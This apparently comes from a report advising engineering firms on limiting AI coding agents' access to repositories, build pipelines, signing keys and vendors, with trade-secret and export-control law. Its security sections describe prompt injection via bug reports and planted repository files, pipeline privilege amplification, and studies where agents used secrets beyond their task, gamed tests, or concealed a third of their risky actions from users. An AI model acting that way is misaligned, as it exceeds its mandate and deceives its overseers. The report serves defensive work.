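With approvals in such short supply, a firm needs to decide where to spend them. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) offers a simple test. In any one session, an agent should have no more than two of these properties:

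- It processes input from sources that the firm doesn't trust.
- It has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- It can change things or communicate with the outside.

An attacker who plants text for an agent to read needs a way in, something worth stealing or damaging, and a way to do it. An agent whose task would give an attacker all three should work only under supervision, such as human approval. Parkinson and colleagues took their forbidden combination from this rule.

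The pump bug has all three properties. The customer's complaint is untrusted, the source code is sensitive, and the agent submits a change and posts in the team's chat. Most customer bug reports would also fail the test, so a firm that adopts the rule has to change how its agents work.

The firm could keep the untrusted text away from the agent. Meta describes a hypothetical internal coding agent that works on production systems and receives only material from approved authors. At the pump company, an engineer could read the complaint and describe the fault for the agent in a few sentences. The firm would also have to block web searches and the documentation of unfamiliar public packages, which agents often need.

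Restricting what the agent can do with its results is usually easier. The agent could read the complaint and the code, but work on an isolated machine with no access to outside websites. It could submit its fix only as a proposal in the private repository, and a colleague would have to approve it before it took effect. The colleague would then make one decision in code review, where Wu and colleagues found that many developers were careful, instead of someone answering dozens of prompts about commands. The isolation is essential because a command can leak a file without leaving a trace in the code under review.

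Meta also lets an agent change its properties partway through a session. For example, it might search the web and then permanently lose its outside connection before opening internal systems. Parkinson and colleagues' sticky labels would rule this out. Meta's version is more practical and should prevent theft if the connection is actually off. But instructions planted on a website could still lead the agent to damage internal systems, so it should also lose the power to change them.

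The rule targets outsiders who plant instructions and does little about an agent's own mistakes. Meta's hypothetical coding agent satisfies the rule because it has only two of the properties, yet it can change production systems, and one misread request could take them down. Meta says the rule supplements least privilege and does not replace it. Such an agent still needs tight limits on which systems it can access for each task, even if everything it reads comes from trusted colleagues.

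## How should agents be let into repositories and build systems?

Access limits matter most at the design repository and the build system, because an engineering firm keeps its products there. Read and write access need separate rules. An agent with read access can leak a trade secret, which nobody can undo. A bad change can reach customers, but a colleague has a chance to catch it first, and the repository keeps the earlier version.

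Engineers also read far more than they change. *Why Google Stores Billions of Lines of Code in a Single Repository* reports that the company's main repository held about a billion files in 2015. Most engineers could browse nearly all of it, but an average workspace, which stored only the files an engineer had modified, held fewer than ten. A firm can therefore keep an agent's write access narrow even when it can't predict what the agent will need to read.

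Some firms start by giving agents read-only access. Cloudflare's *WriteGuard* reports that the company's internal agents connect to 27 tool servers, all of which began as read-only. Staff later wanted more than read access. Read-only access protects the code from bad changes but does nothing to prevent leaks.

### Whole repositories or single directories

The simplest limit is to give an agent access to only one repository. GitHub, Microsoft's code-hosting service, offers Copilot cloud agent, which works on a rented machine and proposes changes. According to Microsoft's *Agent execution limits and protections*, it can access only the repository where it is working. If the pump company keeps each product in its own repository, an agent fixing the pump controller can't read the turbine code, even without a rule written to stop it.

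Limiting an agent to one repository works only if the repositories are small. At Google, full-time engineers could see more than 99% of the files in the main repository, so this limit would have barely restricted an agent there. Google protected the rest with access lists on individual files, and it logged every read and write. An article about Google's repository acknowledges that a single repository would suit a company poorly if its groups hide large parts of their code from each other.

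Whether a firm can limit reading by directory depends on its version-control system. Google's system is centralized, so a server handles each read and can check the file's access list. Git, which most software teams use, normally copies the whole repository to the user's machine. *Path-Based Access Control* points out that once the copy is there, no method can securely stop the user from reading any part of it. The copy also includes the history, so an agent could read a design deleted years ago.

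In 2018, before coding agents existed, an engineer at the chip designer AMD asked Git's developers about limiting read access to individual directories (Coiner (2018), in *git, monorepos, and access control*). US export-control law covered AMD's processor cores, and contracts restricted who could see other companies' data. The developers replied that such limits conflict with Git's basic design and would probably leak. Several recommended separate repositories, which Git's documentation also advises for private data. Coiner preferred another suggestion, encrypting the sensitive files, although everyone could still see the files' names and who worked on them.

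Splitting a large repository makes shared code harder to change. At Google, one change can update a shared library and every program that uses it, whereas separate repositories would need a series of coordinated changes. A firm that wants to keep its single repository could have a trusted service copy only the necessary directories into the agent's workspace, without their history, and turn the agent's edits into a proposed change. The agent would lose the history that often explains why a line of code exists, and somebody would have to choose the directories. These drawbacks are worth accepting for restricted code.

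### Chip and machine designs

Engineers divide a chip into blocks, such as a processor core or a memory controller, so the block is a natural unit of access. An agent that tests the memory controller needs its source code, its tests and a description of how it connects to neighboring blocks. The agent rarely needs those blocks' internal designs, which may belong to a customer or supplier. Access by block is easy to enforce if each block has its own repository or directory on a centralized server. It won't help with a fault that spans several blocks, like the chip slowdown whose cause lay in three companies' data.

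Perforce, whose centralized system AMD was using in 2018, now publishes a connector that lets agents search and edit files. The connector enforces the permissions a firm has already set. But Perforce's setup instructions use the engineer's own account name, so an agent working for someone with access to 12 blocks could read all 12. A firm should give the agent an account that can open only the block it is working on. Perforce also provides a read-only setting, which suits any agent that only answers questions.

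Makers of chip-design software have published little about which files their agents can open, although they know the data is sensitive. Paul Cunningham, an executive at one such company, Cadence, says in an IBM case study that the data in its tools "contains some of the most valuable trade secrets of our customers." Cadence (2026) announced that its ChipStack agent runs inside OpenShell, an NVIDIA sandbox that isolates the agent and manages its access to tools and design data. NVIDIA is the first customer and uses the agent to verify its chips.

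Cadence's rival Synopsys (2026) uses the same sandbox for an agent that draws on a chip's specification, design and test repository. Neither company's announcement gives the rules for which files an agent may read. In another announcement, Synopsys (2026) reports that AMD is evaluating Synopsys's autonomous design tools on Microsoft's cloud, but describes no access limits. AMD applies coding agents to software, firmware and some aspects of chip design, according to its *Becoming a 10x Productivity Engineer*.

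NVIDIA's documentation for OpenShell, a sandbox for agents, describes limits on files, network connections, system privileges and the language models an agent may call. The file and privilege limits are fixed once the sandbox starts, so an agent that needs another block has to start again in a new sandbox. This helps keep compartments separate, because the new sandbox need not carry over anything from the last block. Administrators can change the network and model limits while the agent runs, so a firm has to control who may edit them.

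A trial at the chip designer Tenstorrent suggests a cautious way to begin. According to GamesBeat's *Cadence unleashes ChipStack AI Super Agent for chip design*, Tenstorrent spent three months evaluating Cadence's ChipStack agent on three critical blocks and ran it on its own hardware. GamesBeat doesn't say whether the agent could open other blocks, but a firm could easily limit a similar trial to the blocks being tested. Synopsys also lets customers run agents on their own premises. If the model runs in-house too, no outside provider can read the files, which matters if a customer's contract forbids sharing them.

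Other vendors encourage broad access. Amazon's post about its coding tool Kiro, *Bringing agentic AI to silicon development*, argues that hardware teams need an agent that can search specifications, many Git repositories, test logs and design discussions. Engineers would find such an agent useful, but it could gather most of a chip's design in one session. Preeth Chengappa, who leads Microsoft's work with the chip industry, says in Semiconductor Engineering's *Agentic AI* that he wants agents vetted before they do high-end chip design.

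In mechanical design, an agent may also be able to change who has access to a project. Autodesk offers a connector that can add a colleague as an editor in response to a one-sentence request. If the agent confuses two people with similar names, the wrong person gets the drawings. A firm should treat the ability to change access as an administrator's power and withhold it from agents that only need to read or edit designs.

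### Protected branches and second reviewers

Engineers usually make changes on a branch, a separate line of work, and later merge them into the main branch, from which the firm builds its product. On a protected branch, the server enforces rules about who may make changes and how. GitHub lets its agent push to only one branch, either a new branch or the branch of an existing proposal that someone asked it to work on. The repository's protection rules still apply to the agent, and it can't approve or merge its own work. The person who requested the change can't approve it either. Otherwise, one engineer could have an agent write a change and then approve it without anyone else's review.

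SLSA, a public standard for protecting software from tampering, sets out similar rules in levels. Version 1.2, which SLSA (2025) announced in November of that year, added a track for source code:

- Level 1: the firm uses version control.
- Level 2: the system preserves the history and records who made each change.
- Level 3: the system enforces the firm's rules on protected branches.
- Level 4: two trusted people agree to every change on those branches.

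SLSA's *Source* defines a trusted person as a human, so an agent's approval doesn't count. Level 4 requires either that one trusted person upload a change and another review it, or that two trusted people review it. So if the agent counts as the uploader, two people have to review its work. A firm might count the engineer who requested the change as one of them, but this is reasonable only if that engineer has read the change.

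SLSA lets firms exempt "trusted robots" from review, such as a program that routinely updates packages, if no one person can influence the robot's identity or code. A coding agent fits this description poorly, because one outsider's bug report can change what it does even if its code stays the same. Firms should not give coding agents this exemption.

### Isolation and outgoing connections

Protected branches don't stop an agent from leaking what it reads or misusing keys it finds. Running the agent on a temporary machine instead of an engineer's laptop helps, because the machine can hold only the files and credentials needed for one task.

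The firm also has to limit where that machine can send data. GitHub puts its agent behind a firewall, but by default the firewall allows access to public package stores for a dozen or so programming languages and several operating systems, as well as major container registries. A firm could replace these with one internal store of approved packages. GitHub's *Organization firewall settings for Copilot cloud agent* (2026) announced company-wide controls in April, including an option to stop individual repositories from adding permitted sites. By default, the firewall is still configured separately for each repository, so a firm has to turn on the stricter settings.

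GitHub warns that its firewall is not a comprehensive defense. It doesn't cover MCP servers, which connect agents to outside tools, or the setup steps that run before the agent starts. For restricted designs, the firm should also block outgoing connections on its own network, where nothing on the agent's machine can change the rules.

### How a pipeline widens access

An agent in a tightly limited sandbox can still gain power through a pipeline, the series of automated jobs that test and release software. Goel (2026), in *Security Risks in Tool-Enabled AI Agents*, calls this "privilege amplification." At the pump company, it could happen like this:

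1. The agent's sandbox contains the pump code and no keys.
2. The agent writes a fix and a test, then pushes both to its branch.
3. The push starts a pipeline, which runs the test on a build machine.
4. The build machine has a key to the internal package store, because a later job publishes the finished software.
5. The agent's test runs on a machine that holds the key.

The agent can therefore reach everything available to its sandbox and to the jobs that run its code. A review of the sandbox alone would miss the access it gains through those jobs. Goel adds that the agent may be able to read secrets in the pipeline's logs, for example when a failed job prints a key in an error message. Chip firms should check for the same problem in the shared computers that run their simulations, which may have access to many projects' designs.

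By default, GitHub holds the Copilot coding agent's pipeline until a person approves it, as it does for outside contributors to open-source projects. Because waiting slows the work, GitHub introduced a setting in March that lets the jobs run automatically (*Optionally skip approval for Copilot coding agent Actions workflows*, 2026). GitHub warns that this may let unreviewed code write to the repository or access its secrets.

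Splitting the pipeline lets a firm test an agent's code before anyone reviews it, without exposing secrets. Tests of the agent's branch would run automatically on machines with no secrets, and the release job, which has the keys, would run only on code that people have reviewed and merged. The files that define these jobs need especially careful review, because a small edit could give the test machines a key.

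### Goel's experiment

Goel tested these risks with one agent based on OpenAI's GPT-5.1. The agent had five tools, for reading files, writing files, running commands, sending web requests and starting a pipeline. Goel ran each of four scenarios ten times without a safeguard and ten times with a safeguard specific to that scenario. Goel counted a run as unsafe if the agent went beyond its task, for example by using a secret or a privileged tool it didn't need.

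| Scenario | Safeguard | Unsafe runs before | Unsafe runs after |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent can run commands but needs only file tools | A shorter list of tools | 40% | 0% |
| A repository file contains planted instructions | A filter on what the agent reads | 90% | 50% |
| The agent's environment contains secrets | Removal of the secrets | 100% | 0% |
| A pipeline script sends secrets out | A policy check on the script | 100% | 0% |

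The safeguards only slightly reduced how much work the agent completed. With fewer tools, it finished six tasks out of ten instead of seven, and it finished every task in the other scenarios.

Ten runs are too few to establish that a safeguard is reliable. If an agent misbehaved 26% of the time, about one in 20 sets of ten runs would still show no misbehavior. The filter's result could easily be luck, since about one in seven such experiments would show a gap at least as large as nine unsafe runs versus five even if the filter did nothing. Repeating one artificial task is also weak evidence about other tasks, and Goel presents the experiment as an illustration, not an estimate of how common these problems are.

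Tests give very different rates of unsafe behavior. *Knowing When to Stop* (2026) compared 8,868 pairs of coding-agent runs on tasks with deliberate faults. The agents made unsafe requests, including requests that the system refused, in 1.88% of runs with basic tools and 0.34% of runs with one tool added. In a small trial reported in *Agent Meltdowns* (2026), Claude Code with Anthropic's Opus 4.8 showed at least one behavior of medium or high severity in 53 of 80 runs. The tests used different obstacles and definitions of unsafe behavior, so a firm can't use any of these rates to predict its own.

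Goel's results are still useful for choosing between safeguards, because the difference can be explained without statistics. A filter has to recognize every harmful instruction, whereas an agent can't leak secrets that aren't in its environment. Firms should remove keys first and treat filters as an additional safeguard.

### Signing keys and package stores

A pump controller may accept a software update only if it carries the firm's digital signature. Anyone who can use the signing key can make harmful software look genuine, so the key deserves more protection than the code it signs. Build systems can also sign a provenance record, which states what source and process produced a package. SLSA's *Build* sets levels for these records:

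| Build level | Requirement | Main protection |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | None |
| 1 | A record of how the firm built the package | Against mistakes |
| 2 | A hosted build system creates and signs the record | Against tampering after the build |
| 3 | The system also isolates builds from each other and keeps the record's signing secrets away from build steps | Against tampering during the build |

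SLSA notes that its Build Level 2 works partly by deterring people with something to lose, such as employees who might be fired. An agent has no job to lose, so a firm whose build system runs agent-written code should aim for Level 3.

The firm should protect its product-signing keys in the same way. A separate signing service could receive the finished package, check its provenance, confirm that a person has approved it, and return a signature. An agent could then prepare a release without access to the key.

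A valid signature doesn't mean the software is safe. If a tired reviewer merges a harmful change, the build system will correctly record how it built the harmful software. The build levels therefore depend on good source review.

Package stores need protection because one package may go into many products. An agent can safely download approved packages from an internal store, but only the release job should publish to it. GitHub's agent checks newly added outside packages against a database of known malware and serious vulnerabilities. Such a database can't include undiscovered attacks, so a person should approve each outside package before its first use.

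### Who can review all these changes?

Suppose the pump company has 50 engineers, their agents propose eight changes per engineer each day, and a careful review takes 15 minutes. The reviews would take 100 hours a day, or two hours per engineer. If each engineer can spare only one hour, half the changes will have to wait or be merged unread. Requiring two reviewers for each change would double the review time.

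Years before coding agents, automated systems made about 24,000 changes to Google's main repository on a typical workday, compared with 16,000 by people. One tool, Rosie, split large clean-ups into small patches and sent them to the engineers responsible for each directory. The patches took up so much of the reviewers' time that in 2013 Google began to vet large clean-ups in advance, and the number of changes through Rosie fell the following year. An engineering firm could limit how many unreviewed agent changes each team may have, so that agents have to wait when reviewers fall behind.

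A useful reviewer knows the code, didn't request the change and has time to read it. Google requires each directory's owners to approve changes to it, which helps ensure that the reviewer knows the code. Restricted designs are harder to review because the reviewer also needs clearance, which only a few people may have. Agents should make fewer changes to those designs, however fast they can produce them.

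Reviewers also need to see the change in a form that a person can judge. SLSA requires readable comparisons for text and recommends aids such as rendered images for other files. A mechanical engineer can't review a new pump housing by reading the file's raw data, and a chip designer may learn more from a simulation than from the edited code. Reviewers should also have the agent's log, because the agent's own summary may leave things out. In *Agent Meltdowns*, Opus 4.8 did not disclose 32% of its medium- and high-severity behaviors to the user.

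Automated tests can take over some of the code review. LinearB, which sells software for managing engineering teams, describes AMD engineers who define tests before an agent starts, because agents can write too much code for anyone to read line by line. But LinearB also mentions an agent that took an unexpected shortcut, and *Overeager Coding Agents* (2026) includes gaming the tests among the out-of-scope actions it looks for. Tests are a good check only if the agent can't change them unnoticed, so a person should review any change to an existing test.

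A second model can also review the agent's code. GitHub's agent gets an automated review before it finishes, which should remove some ordinary errors and save people time. But two copies of one model may miss the same flaw, so the automated review should not count as one of the required approvals. The firm could instead use it to sort changes by how much human review they need. A corrected comment needs only a glance, while an edit to the pump's emergency shutdown needs an expert. If no expert has time, the firm should leave the change unmerged.

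### Suggested access for each asset

The limits below are the most access an agent should have, and task-scoped permissions can narrow them further. A session that involves several assets should follow the strictest row that applies.

| Asset | Reading | Changing | Reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public code | The whole repository, in a session with no private files | The agent's own branch, with approval from someone other than the requester | The code is already public, but outsiders can plant instructions in it and customers may run it |
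| Ordinary product code | One repository or a few copied directories, with outgoing connections limited to the model and approved internal services | The agent's own branch, tests without secrets, and approval from a code owner who didn't request the change | Agents are very useful here, and narrow access limits a leak to one product |
| Core designs, including customers' and suppliers' files | One block at a time in a sandbox, using an in-house model or one that the files' owner has approved | Proposals only, with two cleared reviewers and simulation results where relevant | A leak could expose years of work or break a contract, and a firm can't easily fix a chip after manufacture |
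| Internal package store | Approved packages only | No direct publishing | One bad package can affect many products |
| Signing keys | None | None, with a separate service to sign approved releases | A stolen key can make any software look genuine, and no engineering task requires an agent to see one |

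## What must a firm do to keep its trade secrets protected in law?

Access limits also matter in court. If a leaked design reaches a competitor, in most places the firm can sue for misuse of a trade secret only if it had already taken reasonable steps to protect the design. The main American law for such suits is the Defend Trade Secrets Act (DTSA).

### The legal test

The law firm Ropes & Gray's *Is Your Secret Safe with AI* (2026) sets out the DTSA's three conditions for a trade secret:

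- The owner has taken reasonable measures to keep the information secret.
- Other people don't generally know it and can't readily find it out by proper means.
- It has actual or potential economic value because others don't know it.

A firm that sues must also prove that the defendant misappropriated the secret and that the misappropriation caused or threatened damage. Theft, deception and breach of a confidentiality duty count as improper means, but reverse engineering and independent development generally don't.

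The EU's 2016 Trade Secrets Directive and the UK's 2018 regulations use nearly the same test, including the duty to take reasonable steps. British firms can also sue for breach of confidence, an older, judge-made claim that doesn't require reasonable steps as a separate condition.

Agents affect all three conditions. If an agent can reconstruct a design from public sources, a court might decide that the design was readily ascertainable. IPWatchdog's *Navigating Recent Developments in Generative AI and Trade Secret Protection* (2026) found no reported decision on this as of April. Agents may also make it easier for a competitor to buy a pump and lawfully work out how its controller behaves. Secrets that stay inside the firm, such as test data and failed designs, are safer from such reverse engineering. They may also gain value, because a firm can train its own models on old records.

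An agent's standing instructions might be a trade secret too. In 2025 a medical AI company, OpenEvidence, sued a competitor for allegedly extracting the instructions behind its product. The suit ended soon after it began, according to Chambers' *Trade Secrets 2026* (2026), so it didn't settle whether such instructions qualify.

### Does sending code to a model provider give the secret away?

An agent working on the pump controller repeatedly sends code to the model provider. The US Supreme Court held in 1984 that an owner who discloses a trade secret to someone with no duty of confidentiality loses the right to it. Two trial courts applied similar reasoning to AI tools in early 2026.

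In the first case, *Trinidad v. OpenAI Inc*, Rebecca Trinidad, who had no lawyer, accused OpenAI of taking "frameworks" she had developed while using ChatGPT. The US District Court for the Northern District of California dismissed the claim in January because she had described no measures to keep the frameworks secret and had voluntarily shared them with OpenAI, which had no duty to protect them. Trinidad argued that OpenAI's terms gave her ownership of ChatGPT's output, but the judge held that owning information doesn't make it secret.

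The second case, *United States v. Heppner*, concerned a criminal defendant in New York. The FBI had seized about 31 documents recording his exchanges with Anthropic's Claude, and his lawyers claimed attorney-client privilege over them. The judge rejected the claim in February, partly because Claude is not a lawyer. The exchanges also weren't confidential, since Anthropic's privacy policy allowed it to train on users' inputs and disclose them to third parties.

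Neither ruling means that using an AI model destroys a trade secret. Trinidad's complaint described no steps to protect the secrets, *Heppner* wasn't a trade-secret case, and other judges don't have to follow either decision. Both courts looked at what the provider had promised, so a firm with a business contract is in a stronger position.

No court seems to have settled whether such a contract is enough. IPWatchdog called this an open question in April, and Ropes & Gray's July review cites no ruling that answers it. The firm has a good argument that it is enough. IPWatchdog compares an enterprise license to a confidentiality agreement with a consultant, which courts have long accepted as a reasonable measure. But it expects judges to also consider who could use the system, what the firm's policies allowed and whether staff were trained.

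A firm's business contract with an AI provider doesn't cover an engineer's personal account. In 2023 Samsung engineers put confidential source code into ChatGPT to check it for errors, and the company then banned the tool (Troutman Pepper Locke, 2026). According to IPWatchdog, blanket bans are counterproductive because employees get around them. A firm would do better to give engineers an approved agent and forbid personal accounts for company work.

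### Terms to settle with the provider

| Subject | What the firm should ask for | Why it matters |
|---|---|---|
| Confidentiality | A duty to keep inputs and outputs secret that also binds subcontractors | Disclosure without such a duty can end protection |
| Training | No training on the firm's data, under a setting that individual engineers can't change | Default terms may allow it |
| Retention | Prompt deletion, including search indexes and saved sessions, with every exception listed | Stored copies can leak or acquire new uses |
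| Staff access | Access only for stated purposes, with a record of each use | The provider's employees become possible sources of a leak, and export law may restrict who they can be |
| Audit | Independent checks that the provider does what it promised | The firm can't see inside the provider's systems |

Defaults for using customer data vary by product, so a firm has to check each one. GitHub may train on users' data unless they opt out, according to its *Updates to our Privacy Statement and Terms of Service* (2026). ConductAtlas' *Cursor Data Use Privacy Overview* quotes terms from September 2026 for Cursor, a coding tool. Under those terms, Cursor won't train on customers' data when a setting called Privacy Mode is on, but may store and train on their code and prompts when it is off.

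"Zero data retention" usually has exceptions. Cursor says in its terms that it has zero-retention agreements with all its model providers, but the terms allow storage for investigation if a prompt triggers an abuse detector. Anthropic, citing safety work, began keeping data for 30 days when it released its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models, even though several business customers had zero-retention agreements, according to Axios' *SpaceXAI wipes customer data after Grok uploads sensitive information* (2026). A firm should therefore recheck the terms before switching models, even if the provider stays the same.

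The firm also needs contract terms with every company that handles its data on the way to the model provider. Cursor, for example, routes requests through its own servers even if the customer pays another provider for the model. A firm that chose a provider for its strict contract would still send its code to Cursor first.

Contracts govern what a supplier may do with data but don't show how much data a tool sends. In July 2026 a researcher found that Grok Build, a coding assistant from SpaceX's AI unit, SpaceXAI, was uploading whole repositories. In one test it sent 5.1 gigabytes for a task that needed 192 kilobytes. SpaceXAI promised to delete the data and said that it never keeps code from customers with zero-retention agreements. Axios noted that it was unclear how customers could verify the deletion. A firm can detect such uploads by measuring a tool's outgoing traffic in a trial on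 code that contains no secrets.

### When the supplier gets a new owner

Even a carefully chosen supplier can change owners. In April 2026 Cursor announced a partnership with SpaceXAI to train models. Dina (2026) reports in *SpaceX makes its $60bn Cursor takeover official* that SpaceX signed a binding deal in June to buy Cursor's maker, Anysphere, for $60 billion in stock. Cursor (2026) announced on August 14 that the purchase was complete. By November 30 the tool was called Grok Build, a name SpaceX had previously used for its own assistant that had uploaded whole repositories. A satellite maker that had connected its code to an independent startup in March now had a coding tool owned by a competitor.

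Cursor and SpaceXAI were already working together on training before the sale closed. Cursor's *Grok 4.5* describes a model trained jointly with SpaceXAI on "trillions of tokens of Cursor data," including users' interactions with codebases. That data should have excluded customers with Privacy Mode on. For other customers, Cursor promises in an undated listing in Slack's app directory to use stored data "never for third-party training." If that promise was in force at the time, joint training with a separate company may have conflicted with it, though Cursor might have complied if it did not share the data.

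People at both companies saw the risk. In May xAI's top lawyer told staff to limit their contact with Cursor employees to what the partnership required, according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk's xAI Warns Staffers to Limit Contact With Cursor Employees* (2026). Cursor employees later investigated whether confidential data had reached SpaceX for training, according to The Information's *Cursor Staff Investigated Whether Confidential Data Reached SpaceX for AI Training*, though the investigation doesn't prove that any had.

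A sale like this doesn't automatically end trade-secret protection. When one company buys another's shares, the acquired company normally remains bound by its contracts, including confidentiality duties. But the new owner may change the standard terms or want to share data with its other businesses. A customer that learns of the sale and does nothing may later find it harder to argue that it took reasonable measures.

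OpenAI's contract to supply models to Cursor allowed it to cancel for a limited time after a change of control. In *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* (2026), published two weeks after the purchase closed, OpenAI announced that it would use this right and proposed to end access on November 12. It cited past contract violations by Elon Musk's companies, but it competes with those companies and so is not a neutral judge. The parties have since extended the cutoff without announcing an end date, according to AlternativeTo's *SpaceX rebrands Cursor as Grok Build* (2026).

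Engineering firms could ask for a similar clause. It should require notice of a sale, let the firm leave without penalty, and make the supplier delete the firm's code before the new owner's other businesses can use it. A small firm on standard terms probably won't get all this, but it can still keep a list of every repository and credential that each tool can use, so it can disconnect the tool on the day a sale becomes public. Disconnecting won't remove anything a model has already learned from the firm's code.

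### Does broad access weaken the firm's claim?

Suppose the pump company sues a former contractor for stealing its turbine design. The contractor's lawyers discover that any engineer could read the turbine files by asking a shared agent, and they argue that the company never treated the design as secret.

No court seems to have ruled on this argument. *Trinidad* and *Heppner* both concern disclosure to an outside company, not access within a firm. Still, the argument would have some force, because the reasonable-measures test depends on what the owner actually did. IPWatchdog advises firms to apply the same need-to-know limits to AI tools as to paper documents and to keep access logs. Baker Donelson's *The Invisible Insider*, an alert from another law firm, adds that a written policy isn't enough, and the systems holding the secrets should enforce the limits.

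The damage that broad agent access does to a trade-secret claim should depend on who can benefit from that access. The worst case is a shared service account that lets engineers get around an access list. Under the intersection rule, even thousands of agents give no employee access to anything new, so the company could show a judge that its access list still worked.

A firm doesn't have to prove that its protection was perfect. The jury convicted Linwei Ding even though Google had long overlooked his uploads. Gershenson and Pope (2026), in *Trade Secrets 2026*, worry that AI could start an arms race in which firms spend too much on protection to keep up with the legal standard. A pump manufacturer can reasonably concentrate its protection on the few designs it would go to court over.

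### Leaving with a summary instead of files

Copied files leave evidence that investigators know how to find. But an agent can read hundreds of documents and write a summary that contains their substance without matching any of them, so software that looks for copies won't detect it. Logging what agents read and write would often reveal such theft. Logging is also the main recommendation of the law firm Baker Donelson, which goes too far in calling the theft "undetectable."

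Trade secret law covers improperly acquiring, disclosing or using a secret, even if no one copied a file, because a summary can also contain the secret. Proving a violation is difficult, though. If an engineer leaves a pump company with a two-page summary of its controller design, the company has to identify the secret, show that the engineer took it improperly, and connect any later use to the summary.

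"Our controller know-how" is too vague to count as an identified secret. The company would need to point to something specific, such as a set of timing values and the tests behind them. It may have some time to do this. Thompson Hine's *Trade Secret Quarterly February 2026* (2026) reports an appeals court's view that when the parties to a DTSA claim dispute how precisely the owner has described the secret, judges should usually resolve the dispute at summary judgment or trial and rarely dismiss the claim as a discovery sanction.

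Proving that a new employer used the secret is harder still. xAI sued OpenAI after two xAI engineers allegedly moved source code to their personal devices and went to work for OpenAI. Judge Rita Lin dismissed the claim in February 2026 because xAI hadn't shown that OpenAI encouraged the copying (Daily Journal, *xAI's lawsuit against OpenAI dismissed with leave to amend*). She dismissed it again in June, this time without permission to amend, holding that asking a new hire about past work is not the same as encouraging theft (Bloomberg Law, *OpenAI Again Defeats X.AI Trade Secrets Suit Over Code, Ex-Staff*, 2026).

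That claim failed even though xAI could point to copied files. Beck Reed Riden's *The Black Box Problem in AI Trade Secret Litigation* notes that the court never reached the question of how xAI could prove that OpenAI had used the code. With only a summary, the pump company would have to rely on similarities between products. Matching timing values would be good evidence if a competent engineer could have chosen many others, but a similar overall design would be weak evidence because a competitor may have developed it independently.

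A claim against the departing employee is more promising, because the firm only has to prove what that person did. In *West Technology v. Sundstrom*, two companies accused a former salesman of recording confidential calls with an AI transcription tool. In February 2024, a judge ordered him to return any internal documents and swear that he had kept nothing, and the parties settled that November, according to Law360's *West Technology Group, LLC et al v. Sundstrom* (2024). The pump company could seek a similar order for an agent's summary, but only if it knew or suspected that the summary existed.

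This makes logs essential. Baker Donelson warns that most business AI systems don't keep complete records by default, and recommends storing every request, output and tool call for at least three years in a form that nobody can alter. An engineering firm can store these records itself even if the model provider deletes its own copies immediately.

Baker Donelson also recommends reviewing a departing employee's use of agents over the 90 days before they gave notice. That may be too short for engineers with access to core designs. Ding's main series of uploads ended almost eight months before he resigned, so a 90-day review would have caught only a later upload that December. Keeping records of agent use for longer also creates a risk, because they will contain summaries of the firm's best designs. The firm should restrict access to these records at least as tightly as to the designs themselves.

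## What do export controls require when an agent handles controlled data?

A firm can break US export law even if no design reaches a competitor, because showing a controlled drawing to a foreign colleague in the same office can count as exporting it. Export law was one reason the AMD engineer asked Git's developers in 2018 for a way to limit who can read a directory. Such limits matter more with agents, which can copy what they read into chats and indexes and onto another company's servers.

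### The two sets of rules

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) enforces the Export Administration Regulations (EAR). These mainly concern dual-use items, which have both civilian and military uses. But *Part 734*, which sets the regulations' scope, applies them to almost every item in the United States, with exceptions such as published information. Whether an item covered by the EAR needs a license depends on what it is, where it is going and who will use it.

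The State Department enforces the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR), which cover weapons and other defense items on the US Munitions List.

The EAR and the ITAR both control information as well as goods. The EAR term is "technology," roughly the information needed to develop, produce or use an item. The ITAR term is "technical data," which the National Law Review describes as information and software for every stage of a defense item's life, from design to modification. Friling Law's guide *ITAR & AI-Enabled Defense Technologies* (2026) adds that classification depends on the content, whatever the file type. An agent's two-line summary of a missile part can therefore be technical data, just as the original drawing is.

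An export includes both sending something out of the country and releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States, which is called a deemed export. A foreign person is, roughly, anyone who is not a US citizen, a permanent resident or a protected refugee. Having a work visa doesn't change whether someone is a foreign person.

Under the EAR, technology is released when a foreign person learns it by inspecting something or through a spoken or written exchange. A shared screen or a chat message is enough. Compiled software, or "object code," is exempt from the deemed-export rule, so a foreign engineer in Ohio may be able to run a controller's compiled program but not read its source code.

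The EAR and ITAR treat nationality differently. Under the EAR, a deemed export counts as an export to the person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency. Under ITAR, it counts as an export to every country where the person holds or has ever held citizenship, and to any country of permanent residency. If an engineer was born in China and is now only a Canadian citizen, releasing controlled data to them is an export to Canada under the EAR, but to both countries under ITAR.

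### Who can see the data through an agent?

An agent has no nationality and can't hold an export license. What matters is which people learn something through it.

| Who might see the data | When a release happens | How settled this is |
|---|---|---|
| The person asking | A foreign engineer reads controlled details in the agent's answer | Follows directly from the regulations |
| Readers of the output | A foreign colleague reads controlled details in a chat, report or code comment | Follows directly from the regulations |
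| Other users of the same index or memory | A foreign colleague's search returns a controlled passage that the agent saved | Follows from the regulations, though they don't mention agents |
| The model provider's staff | A foreign employee of the provider inspects the firm's inputs | A release is likely, but who needs the license is less clear |

Giving someone access to controlled technology does not always count as releasing it. *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, an essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog, says BIS explained in 2016 that potential access doesn't count because it reveals nothing. Friling Law is more cautious about ITAR and warns that giving a foreign engineer access to a repository may be a deemed export. A firm should block the access in either case. If it discovers a gap, it will need to know whether anyone used it, so its logs should record which files the agent opened and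 what the agent showed each person.

The provider's staff are the hardest group for a firm to check. In a 2011 advisory opinion, BIS concluded that a cloud provider doesn't need deemed-export licenses for foreign IT staff who can access customers' controlled data, because the provider isn't the exporter. Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs* (2026) cautions that this opinion and two related ones depend on the specific facts of each case and address providers' duties, not their customers'. The customer may still be the exporter. The 2011 opinion also interprets only the EAR, so a firm can't rely on it for ITAR data.

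The EAR also cover credentials, requiring authorization to share "access information" if the person sharing it knows that this will lead to an unauthorized release. Latham & Watkins explain that access information can be a password, a decryption key or even a file's location. An engineer may therefore need a license to give a foreign contractor's agent a key to a controlled repository.

### A summary in the team channel

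Suppose the pump company's drawing of a turbine blade is on the Commerce Control List and requires a license for India. A US engineer in Ohio asks an agent why the blades crack in testing. The team's chat channel has 12 members, including an Indian citizen who works in the same building on a visa.

1. The agent opens the drawing for the engineer. This isn't an export, because the drawing stays in the country and only a US person sees it.
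2. The agent sends the drawing's contents to a US provider's servers in Virginia, where only US persons have access. This isn't an export either. Sending them to servers in Ireland could be one, even if nobody there read them.
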